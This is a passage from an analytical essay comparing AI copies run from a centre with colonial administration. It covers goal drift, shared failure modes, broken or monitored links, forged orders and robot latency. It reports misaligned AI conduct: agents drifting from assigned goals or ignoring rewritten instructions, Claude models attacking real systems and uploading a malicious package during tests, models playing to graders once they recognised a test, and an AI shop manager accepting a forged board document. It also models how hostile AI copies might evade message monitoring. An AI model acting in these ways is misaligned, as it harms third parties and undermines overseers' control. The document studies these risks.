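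Some of this applies less to language models than to brains. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so a copy stores much of what it learns in notes that other copies can read. Specialist copies can therefore pool their knowledge more easily, at least until they need separate training. Hanson's doubt about the small file applies more directly to language models, because developers often give an agent its goal in a few sentences of instructions.

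### How often to reset

The delegation model shows what a reset costs. A fresh copy lacks local knowledge, so it begins with the same loss, k = 2, that the centre bears when it decides from afar. Suppose the copy learns steadily and eliminates this loss over ten days. Meanwhile its aims drift, so that b² starts at zero and grows by 0.05 a day. If the centre resets the copy every T days, and T is at least ten, the average loss is

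0.025T + 10/T.

The first term is the cost of drift and the second is the cost of relearning. Their sum is smallest at T = 20.

| Time between resets | Average loss from drift | Average loss from missing knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.03 | 1.90 | 1.93 |
| 20 days | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 days | 2.50 | 0.10 | 2.60 |

Central command over the half-day link loses 2.5. Delegation loses less than that if the centre resets the copy every 20 days, but slightly more if it resets the copy every 100 days. If b² grew by more than 0.2 a day, drift would add more to the loss than learning removed. The centre would then do best to reset the copy as often as it could and accept a loss of nearly 2. This result is a numerical version of Hanson's objection.

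Shulman's later snapshots would preserve what a copy had learned, but also any drift in its aims. The centre would have to test each snapshot again, and if every post had a different one, it could no longer rely on a single test for all of them.

Restoring an agent's original instructions may not remove the drift either if it keeps its notes. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received a changed description of itself, built up 50 items of memory, and then got its original description back. In one run, its answers stayed nearly as far from the originals as they were before the description was restored, probably because the memories were still in its context. Clearing the memories too gives the model exactly its original inputs, so only random variation in its answers remains. However, the experiment measured differences in the meaning of the answers, and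 memories can change what an agent talks about without changing what it wants.

### Goal drift in present agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal without ordering it to change. They scored each agent's drift from its assigned goal on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

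All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Instructions that called it the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money into the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after long profit phases it sometimes failed to sell all those it already held.

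To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift fell sharply, so context length was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random sentences, the models that had drifted most tended to do worst. This suggests that agents imitate their own past conduct, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

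Newer models resist the pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same fund to test models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters. They then gave the other models the record of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and had them continue for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

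Another test more closely resembles a centre giving new orders to an existing copy. Each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The experimenters then rewrote its instructions to call for lower emissions but left its own earlier messages in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to cutting emissions at once, and a version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting usually did too.

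These results depend on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered after taking over from a drifted agent. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may leave less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. Still, the fund experiments show that drift can pass from one agent to another through the written record, even if the weights don't change. A centre that replaced a drifting copy but gave its successor all the old correspondence might have to replace the successor too.

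### Telling a changed aim from a mistake

Some of what these studies count as drift is ordinary error. Several of Menon's models correctly identified that they should return to profit and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell their environmental stocks. GPT-5-mini also followed the goal imperfectly under vaguer instructions, but followed it consistently once the instructions said that the budget included existing holdings, so it had probably misinterpreted the earlier wording. By contrast, when Arike's team asked agents to state their goals at the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini gave a wrong one most of the time, so its stated aim had changed along with its conduct.

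*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two failures that can look alike from outside. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the agent's later contexts. In "binding drift", the goal is still there, but the agent attaches it to the wrong object. An agent told to reinforce the northern fort might forget the order, or remember it and reinforce the southern fort. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes errors that accumulate in memory. An agent that repeatedly summarises its notes may lose facts, and one that keeps reusing a clumsy method may never learn a better one. All of these failures can occur without a change in the agent's aims.

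The distinction matters because the centre can average out independent mistakes but not a shared aim. Suppose that each copy's estimate of the best action differs from the centre's ideal by a common leaning b plus an independent random error with variance e². If the centre averages the estimates of n copies, its expected loss is

b² + e²/n.

With b² = 1 and e² = 9, the loss is 10 for one copy, 2 for nine copies, and 1.09 for a hundred. Adding more copies would never bring the loss below 1.

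### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested having one instance of a model supervise another in a real business. In the first phase, Claudius, a version of Claude, lost money running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly because staff talked it into selling goods too cheaply. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

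The number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash, the manager, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole sale. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". The shop began to make money, but Anthropic thought this might have happened in spite of its manager.

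Neither agent was cheating the other, so b between them may have been close to zero. But both departed from what the owner wanted, and in the same direction. Anthropic suspected that training them to be helpful had made them act more like friends than merchants. It also observed that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to agree. A human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

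Two simpler changes worked better. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and it gave a third agent, Clothius, the separate job of designing and selling merchandise. Even so, Wall Street Journal reporters who tried the shop persuaded Claudius to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. According to the newspaper's account in To Vima, they also staged a successful "boardroom coup" against the manager, Cash. Cash accepted a forged board document that Claudius had passed on, and everything in the shop became free.

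### The same fault in many places

In the summer of 2026, several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website in four separate runs. According to Anthropic, each incident involved a single copy that did not try to coordinate with others or conceal its actions.

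The false premise probably explains only part of this. When Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and sometimes tried to stop it. Anthropic called these actions misaligned but narrow in scope. An agent can therefore diverge from its principal without having a private goal, if it gives its assigned task too much weight relative to everything else the principal cares about.

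Other models acted differently under the same false premise. According to The Next Web, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and an internal research model attacked third parties' systems. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so even models with different weights can share a cause of failure if they work in the same set-up.

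George Geyer's hidden beaver skins were a problem at one post. The Hudson's Bay Committee could tolerate him or replace him, and his dishonesty did not make the governor of the next post dishonest. If copies of one model ran every post, a flaw in the weights would be present at all of them from the start. A deception that worked on one copy might also work on the rest, and a change of allegiance from training or a software update could affect them all on the same day.

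Suppose a centre has 100 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If they share one cause of failure, either all fail or none do. The middle column of the table is based on a 0.5 per cent chance of a fault that affects every agent, with independent failures making up the rest of each agent's 1 per cent.

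| | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 0.5% | 1% |

A shared cause of failure is an advantage when a single failure would be catastrophic. If one failure would start a war, for example, a shared cause reduces the chance of war from 63 per cent to 1 per cent. But most empires could survive one disloyal governor, and a ruler who mainly fears losing every province at once should much prefer independent failures.

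A shared weakness is also more dangerous when an enemy looks for it. Suppose each trick an enemy devises has a 1 per cent chance of fooling a particular model. If he can practise on a private copy, he has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one trick that works in 500 attempts. If the copies at the posts respond in the same way, he can use that trick on all of them, whereas somebody bribing human governors would have to learn what each one wanted.

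### Varying, testing and cross-checking copies

The centre can give its copies different instructions, notes and roles, which may be enough to stop some tricks from working on every copy. In Menon's experiments, even runs of the same model often differed considerably after the model took over a drifted agent's record, so copies with the same weakness did not always fail together. A flaw that does not depend on context would remain, and the centre would need separately trained models to guard against it.

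Staffing an empire's posts with two models instead of one makes a total collapse much less likely but partial collapses more frequent. Suppose there are 100 posts, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fault that disables all its copies. If one model fills every post, the chance of losing all 100 is 1 per cent. If two models fill 50 posts each, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent, but the chance of losing at least 50 posts rises from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent.

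Differences between agents also increase the amount of testing needed. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, a saved copy would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. Those 299 trials would cover every post that used the same model with the same instructions. A hundred agents that differed in important ways would need 29,900 trials, 299 for each. The trials are useful only if agents behave in tests as they do at work, but Højmark's team found transcripts in which models recognised a test and chose what they thought the graders wanted to see.

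Cross-checking depends even more on variety among the agents. If two agents must approve an order and each independently misses 1 per cent of faults, both will miss a fault in about one of every 10,000 faulty orders. If they always miss the same faults, that rises to one in 100, and the second agent adds nothing. Claudius and Seymour Cash both approved the onion contract, but a colleague who knew about the law stopped it.

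But a checker with different weights is not a copy, so the centre would have to test its aims separately and decide which model to believe when the two disagreed. This would bring back some of the auditing that Dai expected shared values to make unnecessary. In the AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose as a legal remedy, AI managers would audit even their own subordinates and test the aims of each new agent, because one with different goals could spend the company's money on its own projects.

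## What happens when the channel is cut or watched

Auditing, resetting and cross-checking copies all require a working link between the centre and its posts. The small model covers only how long a message takes over a link that always works. But an opponent may cut the link, read the messages or send false orders, and the centre may fail. Each of these failures leaves a post with different choices and changes a different term of the model.

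### Cutting the link

The first telegraph lines to India crossed several foreign countries, and according to Headrick the British government worried about so many foreigners handling its important messages. The undersea cable of 1870 completed a route entirely under British control. During the South African War of 1899 to 1902, Britain censored messages between South Africa and Europe, and between other European countries and their African colonies south of the Equator.

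On 5 August 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the British ship *Alert* cut the telegraph cables between Germany and the United States, as the Offensive Cyber Working Group's *CS Alert* (2021) recounts. Germany had partly prepared for this by building wireless towers in Africa, East Asia and the Pacific to reach its colonies without British cables, according to *Wireless Telegraphy* (2014) in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The Allies made these towers early targets. Australian forces attacked one on the island of New Britain on 11 September, and the British had destroyed another on Yap by October.

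Undersea cables still carry most traffic between continents. In August 2026 Greenbaum (2026), in *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks*, reported damage to two of Australia's 16 internet cables on the same day, which investigators assumed was sabotage. That spring, Britain, Norway and the United States had disrupted a covert Russian deep-sea exercise off Norway, according to Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*

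The effect of such damage depends on which connections remain. When four cable faults disrupted Vietnam's international connections, operators sent traffic by other routes. Earlier outages there had reduced capacity by about 30 per cent, according to CircleID's *Cable Faults Cut Vietnam's International Internet Capacity by 30%*. Syria fared worse when it lost the use of a single cable to Egypt. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports severe disruption across the country.

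Governments can also disconnect a country without damaging any cables, as the Taliban did in Afghanistan for about two days from 29 September 2025. Satellite links bypass undersea cables, but a whole network can fail at once. On 24 July 2025 a software fault took Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, offline worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian units at the front lost their connections.

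If the link still works but carries less, the main effect is to raise k, the loss from lacking local knowledge, because posts that used to send their whole records must go back to sending summaries. A complete break raises the delay D. The post can then keep following its last order, which fits conditions less well every day, or decide for itself.

Suppose the link fails for 30 days, with s² = 1, k = 2 and a normal delay of half a day. Following the last order causes a loss of 2.5 a day when the link fails, and this daily loss grows by 1 with each further day. A post under the fairly loyal agent (b² = 9) should start deciding for itself after 6.5 days, when the daily loss reaches 9. A perfectly loyal copy that loses m = 4 by not knowing what other posts are doing should start after 1.5 days.

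| What the post does during the outage | Average loss per day |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the last order throughout | 17.5 |
| Fairly loyal agent takes over after 6.5 days | 8.3 |
| Perfectly loyal copy takes over after 1.5 days | 4.0 |

A very disloyal agent (b² = 400) should keep to the last order for the whole month, because his own decisions would be worse. Replacing him with the loyal copy saves 13.5 a day during the outage, though it gained the centre nothing when the link was fast and reliable. Loyalty is therefore valuable even to a centre with excellent communications, if it expects them to sometimes fail.

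### The two generals

A post that takes over during an outage may need to coordinate with another post. The computer scientist Jim Gray gave the standard version of this problem in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will.

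One general sends another the message "attack at dawn". He won't attack until he knows that the message arrived, so the other sends an acknowledgement. The second general then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gives a short proof that no number of messages is enough.

Suppose a procedure sometimes leads to an attack and guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. Some night of attack has the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrives that night, because otherwise the second general would know of no plan. Now suppose the last message that arrived is lost instead, and nothing gets through after it. Its sender notices no difference, so he still attacks, and the procedure guarantees that the other general attacks too. But this attack follows one fewer delivered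 message than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

The proof rules out certainty, but the generals can still make a joint attack very likely. If each messenger independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost, the first general can send three and attack whether or not he hears back. He then attacks alone only one time in a thousand.

An enemy who chooses which messages to stop is harder to deal with. George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a method in which one general picks a secret number between 1 and R and includes it in his messages over R rounds. Each general keeps a score of how much he knows: 1 when he knows that the other is ready, 2 when he knows that the other knows this about him, and so on. At the end he attacks if he knows the secret number and his score is at least that high. The two scores never differ by more than one, so the generals disagree only if the secret number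 equals the higher score, a chance of at most 1/R. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee a lower risk if the enemy may stop any message.

Reducing the risk to one in a thousand therefore takes a thousand rounds. A messenger who needs an hour for each would take nearly six weeks, while two machines exchanging messages every tenth of a second would take 100 seconds. A centrally run AI could get much closer to certainty than any pair of colonial governors. But if the enemy cuts the link halfway through, there is still a roughly even chance that neither side attacks. The method also depends on the enemy being unable to read the messages. If he learned the secret number, he could cut the link just after one general's score reached it and before the other's did.

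### Two sites and one regiment

The generals have to act at the same moment. Most administration needs something easier, such as one record that every post can rely on, but a broken link makes this impossible too. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of a broken network all at once. "Consistency" means that the system answers as if it had a single, up-to-date record, and "availability" means that every request to a working site eventually gets an answer. Gilbert and Lynch proved the conjecture in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002).

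Suppose a northern and a southern post share a reserve regiment, and both list it as free. The link between them fails. The northern post then sends the regiment to a border fort and updates its own record. An hour later, a commander asks the southern post whether the regiment is free. The southern post has received no message, so it has exactly the same information it would have if the regiment had never moved. If it must answer, it will wrongly say that the regiment is free. If it waits until the link returns, the commander gets no answer during the outage. The AI copy running the southern post can't avoid both results, however intelligent it is.

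Central command is one way of making this choice. If a single central site keeps the record and the posts forward every request to it, the answers stay consistent, but a post that loses contact cannot answer. Gilbert and Lynch describe a compromise that uses a time limit. If a message takes at most t seconds and the centre needs at most u seconds to reply, a post that has waited 2t + u seconds without a reply can conclude that a message was lost. It can then answer from its own last record. Answers are accurate while the link works but may be out of date when it fails.

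This compromise depends on knowing the longest time a message can take. Without such a limit, a post cannot tell a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch showed that in that case, a system that always answers cannot guarantee consistency, even when every message gets through.

An AI centre can make the choice separately for each kind of business. The southern post should probably wait before promising the only reserve regiment, but a fort under attack should not wait for permission to shut its gates. The centre could also give each post half the regiment in advance. Both posts could then act during an outage without consulting a shared record, but neither could call on the whole regiment in an emergency.

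### Jamming over Ukraine

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals that pilots use to steer small drones. Drone makers have had to either protect the link or do without it. One way to protect it was to connect the drone to its pilot by a thin optical fibre that unwinds as the drone flies. Radio jamming does not affect signals in the fibre, so D stays close to zero, but the drone must carry the spool and the fibre can snag or break. By 2025 both sides were using such drones in large numbers.

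The other response was on-board guidance, which lets a drone continue towards a target after it loses its pilot's signal. This delegates the last part of the flight to the drone, leaving it far less to decide than a governor who had lost contact with London. If a person has already chosen the target, the drone has little room to pursue the wrong aim, but it can still follow the wrong object.

### When somebody else is listening

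Cutting Germany's cables also helped Britain read German messages, because it pushed them onto wireless, which anyone with a receiver could pick up. 1914-1918-online's *Room 40* describes the Admiralty office that did this work. Within months of the war's start, the British had three German naval codebooks. They took one from a merchant ship off Australia, the Russians shared another from a ship that had run aground in Estonia, and a British trawler brought up the third off the Dutch coast.

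Messages the British could not read were useful too, because direction-finding stations could locate the ship or submarine that sent them. The Admiralty had to decide how often to act on what it knew. If it protected every ship that Room 40 knew to be in danger, the Germans might realise why and change their methods.

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. Germany had no Atlantic cable of its own, so he sent the proposal over other countries' lines, including the American government's diplomatic telegraph. Britain read it and showed it to the Americans. The German Foreign Office refused to believe that anyone had broken its codes. It looked instead for a traitor in its embassy in Mexico, which it eventually cleared. A centre that similarly mistook a compromised link for disloyalty among its copies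 might reset or replace loyal copies and go on using the link.

In the small model, an opponent who reads an order can change conditions before the post carries it out, which raises s². The post can protect itself by keeping quiet, but this raises D. If it communicates only once every 30 days, its orders are on average 15 days older, and the average loss under central command rises from 2.5 to 17.5, the same as the loss from keeping to the last order through a 30-day outage.

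An AI that acts against the people whose computers it uses would have the same difficulty inside its own network. Encryption protects a message in transit, but whoever runs the computer at either end can usually log what a copy of the AI sends and receives. The copies leave more evidence the more they communicate, but they need to communicate to coordinate well.

Suppose a hostile group of 10,000 copies needed to send 2.7 million messages, as many as OpenAI's agents sent while working on the Navier–Stokes problem, and their hosts checked one message in a million, chosen at random. The hosts would have a 93 per cent chance of checking at least one of the group's messages. If the group sent only 2,700 messages, the chance would be about 0.3 per cent, but there would be only about one message for every four copies. Some plans might need no more than this, particularly if each copy could do its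 part alone. A campaign that had to respond to events every hour would need many more.

Checking a message is useful only if the reader understands it and has time to act. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for models that had broken into outside systems, the break-ins had already happened. A host that acts on one message may also reveal to the remaining copies what it is reading, a risk the Admiralty also feared. But unlike the Admiralty, the host can turn off the computers they run on.

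### When the orders are false

An obedient post is in more danger from a forged order than a disobedient one. Suppose there is a chance f that an order comes from an enemy, and that obeying it costs F. The expected loss under central command becomes

(1 − f)(s²D + k) + fF.

With half a day's delay and F = 2,000, delegating to the fairly loyal agent is better once about one order in 300 is false. Ignoring orders can do harm, but a post that questions improbable ones may spare the centre a worse loss. Such caution might have helped Seymour Cash, the AI manager of Anthropic's shop, which accepted a forged document supposedly from the board.

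A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, prevents most forgeries. It improves on the German codebooks because a post needs only a public key to check signatures. An enemy who captured the post could check the centre's orders but not sign new ones. He might resend a genuine old order, so each order also needs a date or number.

Signatures also help when posts pass orders to each other. Suppose the centre tells two posts to advance, and they compare their orders. If an enemy has captured the second post, that post may claim it was told to withdraw. The first cannot tell whether the second is lying or the centre really sent two different orders. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. Without signatures, the loyal members of a group can be sure of agreeing only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty. With signatures, the captured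 post could not support its claim, because it has no signed order to withdraw.

A signature cannot show whether the signer had the right to give the order. If a thief gets the centre's key, or someone inside the centre misuses it, every post will receive genuine-looking orders that serve the wrong principal. This is the most harmful case for copies with b = 0, because they would faithfully carry out every such order.

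### When the centre is gone

A large system can stop because one small part of its centre fails. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that automatically managed network addresses for one database service in Amazon's northern Virginia data centres disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. The customers' own programs were sound, but they could no longer find a service they depended on.

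If the centre is gone for good, D has no limit and central command is impossible. The posts can continue alone, with the loss b² + m, or choose a new centre. Here an AI has an advantage over a human empire, because its weights can run on any suitable computer. The Incas could not replace their emperor with a copy when Pizarro captured him, but a new AI centre could have the same aims and skills as the old one, provided its records also survive somewhere.

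Choosing a new centre is easy if the posts can still talk to one another. They might, for example, have a standing rule that the surviving copy with the highest number takes over. But if a link has broken and the old centre is still running, each side may treat the other as lost, and the system ends up with two centres giving contradictory orders. The usual remedy is to require a majority. If five sites have a vote and the network splits them three against two, the three can choose a centre and the two must wait. The smaller side gives up availability to keep the whole system consistent, which is Gilbert and Lynch's choice again.

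Keeping the centre's authority at several sites protects it against loss but gives thieves more places to steal it from. Suppose that in any year each site has an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed and a separate 1 per cent chance of having its signing key stolen.

| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can sign orders | Chance that a thief can sign orders |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 1% | 1% |
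| Three sites, any one can sign | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Three sites, two must sign | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring two signatures reduces both risks if the sites fail independently. If copies of one model guard all three sites, this may protect the centre much less than the table suggests.

### Acting alike without messages

A defender of the centrally run AI could answer that its copies hardly need the link. They can carry a common plan, and because they have the same weights, each can predict what the others will do. A copy that lost contact would work out what the centre would order and then do it. Its judgment would be very close to the centre's own, whereas Rutherford Alcock had to guess what Lord Russell would think of an attack at Shimonoseki.

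The mathematics of the two generals problem supports part of this answer. The generals fail because they need common knowledge of the attack, which means each knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses proved that messages over an unreliable link cannot create common knowledge. But they allowed for knowledge that designers put into every part of a system beforehand, and for a clock that all the parts share. If both generals had left home with orders to attack at dawn on Friday, they would not have needed a messenger. Real clocks never agree exactly, but few plans require exact agreement.

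A plan that changes when an event occurs is less safe than one that changes at a set time. Suppose every copy has instructions to switch to an emergency plan if it receives nothing from the centre for twelve hours. If a fault cuts off only the southern post, that post switches while the northern one continues with the original plan, even though both have followed their instructions. The southern post can't reliably tell the northern one about the change, because the fault may also have broken the link between the two posts.

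Predicting what other copies will do has a similar limit, because each copy predicts from what it knows. Suppose a decision depends on twenty facts, and for each there is a 2 per cent chance that two copies have different information. They will have the same information about all twenty only 67 per cent of the time. Sharing a model did not stop the programming agents from overwriting each other's work, even though they could also send one another messages.

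The small model can include prediction by setting m to zero when the link fails and raising it by 0.2 a day, as the copies' knowledge of one another goes out of date, until it reaches 4. Over the 30-day outage, m averages about 2.7, and the copies should start deciding for themselves at once. If their aims also drift, with b² growing by 0.05 a day, the average loss rises to 3.4, compared with 4.0 for copies that could not predict one another, even without drift. On these numbers, prediction helps most in the first days of an outage and not at all after the twentieth. Starting m at zero is generous, because copies that understood one another so well would hardly need a centre even when the link worked.

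Being alike can also make it harder for copies to coordinate when they need to do different things. Identical copies with identical information may make the same choice every time, so two of them might both march to relieve one fort and leave another undefended. The centre can prevent this by numbering its copies and giving them different roles in advance, but only for situations it has foreseen.

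If an enemy obtained a copy of the weights and learned what the posts knew when the link failed, he could run the model to find out what they would probably do next, without intercepting any messages. The posts could make some choices at random, but then they would also find it harder to predict one another.

Prediction also does little good if the copies' aims differ. If each copy cares only about its own post, one can predict that another will seize the reserve regiment as soon as the link fails, and the surest way to prevent that is to seize the regiment first.

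## Why machines and helpers on the spot need their own judgment

Some decisions cannot wait for the centre, because a machine in the physical world may have only milliseconds to act. This is true even if the link works, the copies share one aim, and nobody races to seize the reserve regiment.

### Control loops

A moving machine runs a control loop. It measures its surroundings, works out a correction, applies it, and measures again. Each correction is based on the latest measurement, so the loop works only if each pass finishes before the situation has changed much.

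A car at 30 metres per second, an ordinary motorway speed, travels 6 metres during a signal's 0.2-second round trip to a distant data centre, not counting computing time. Suppose its brakes can stop it in 64 metres, and an obstacle appears exactly 64 metres ahead. If the car waits 0.2 seconds for the data centre's order to brake, it hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second, or 33 kilometres an hour.

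A robot has even less time to correct its balance. If its centre of mass is one metre above the ground and it begins to topple, its tilt grows by about 87 per cent in 0.2 seconds, but by only 0.3 per cent in a millisecond. The small model understates this danger because its daily changes are random and partly cancel out, so the loss grows in proportion to the delay D. A toppling robot falls faster the further it has tipped, so its error grows exponentially.

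### A slow model and a fast one

The models that best understand scenes and spoken instructions need more computing hardware than a light robot can carry. A robot can consult such a model over a network, but the answer describes the scene as it was when the camera took the picture. According to *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), a robot that waits for each new answer makes fewer corrections per second, while one that acts on the last answer it received may be responding to a scene that has since changed.

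*Gemini Robotics* (2025), a Google DeepMind technical report, describes a system that divides the work between a large model in the cloud, which responds in under 160 milliseconds, and a small decoder on the robot, which turns the response into movements. The whole process takes about 250 milliseconds. Each response produces a series of commands, so the robot still receives 50 a second and carries out about a dozen in the time a new response takes to arrive.

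For table-top work, a better model seems to have made up for the delay. With extra training on each task, the system packed a lunch box in all 20 trials, which two rival systems running on a computer beside the robot could not do consistently. However, a quarter-second delay would matter more with a moving cyclist than with a slice of bread, which stays still. Google has also made a version that runs on the robot, Gemini Robotics On-Device, which *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) lists as suitable for controlling two-armed and humanoid robots with little delay.

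The robot maker Figure put both the slow and the fast model on board its humanoid. Figure's *Helix* gives their rates, and Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that also walks and balances. The model sizes in the table and the details of the balance controller come from summaries of those write-ups in Alex Knowledge Base's *Helix* and *Introducing Helix 02*.

| Part | Job | Updates per second | Parameters |
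|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model | Understands the scene and the instructions | 7 to 9 | 7 billion |
| Fast model | Sets the positions of the joints | 200 | 80 million |
| Balance controller (Helix 02) | Keeps the robot upright | 1,000 | 10 million |

Between one update of the slow model and the next, the fast model acts about 25 times and the balance controller about 125 times.

The smaller models have different weights from the large one, so they are not copies of it, and a centre that has tested the large model for loyalty would have to test them separately. In Helix, the fast model has only about 1 per cent as many parameters as the slow one. Separate testing may not matter much for a model that only moves joints to keep a robot balanced, since it has little scope to pursue an aim of its own and is more likely to fail by being clumsy. It matters more for a reduced model that interprets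 instructions and plans without the centre. Robots of one type can still all carry the same small model, making them copies of one another but not of the centre.

### What a driverless car decides for itself

Driverless cars have tested this division of labour on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, explained its system in a February 2026 letter answering questions from Senator Edward J. Markey, whose office published it. Software on the car does all the steering, braking and collision avoidance. When it meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote worker, who might suggest a path around an obstacle, but the car can reject the advice. About 70 workers are on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

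Half of these workers are in the United States and half in the Philippines. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds each way to the American centres and 250 to the Philippine ones, so a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 9 or 15 metres during the round trip. If the worker takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels 150 metres in that time. Waymo writes that its software settles the vast majority of its questions before anybody answers.

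Driving a car from a distance is more sensitive to delay than advising it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car, but only at up to 10 miles an hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difficult judgment happens on board.

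The person at the centre can also know less than the machine on the spot. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The car would have done better without consulting the worker, and its ability to reject bad advice did not help.

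### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledges that the delays sometimes added to congestion, though it blames the gridlock mainly on the power cut and the dead lights.

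According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo manager Chinmay Jain later told the city's supervisors that the cars had coped at first but that the trouble grew into the evening. Local News Matters reported that more than 1,500 cars were out of action. The backlog probably did not stop all of them, because Waymo also suspended its service and told cars to pull over. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one emergency dispatcher waited on hold with the company for 53 minutes. In a filing with the state regulator, San Francisco listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

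A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can build. Suppose 70 workers each need ten seconds per question, so together they can answer 420 a minute. Suppose also that 1,000 cars each reach another dark junction after each minute of driving and always send a question. With only 420 cars released a minute, each car gets through one junction every 2.4 minutes and spends 1.4 of those minutes waiting. With 2,000 cars, the wait rises to almost 3.8 minutes. On a normal day the same workers might be idle much of the time, because different cars run into difficulties at different moments, but the power cut gave all the cars the same difficulty at once.

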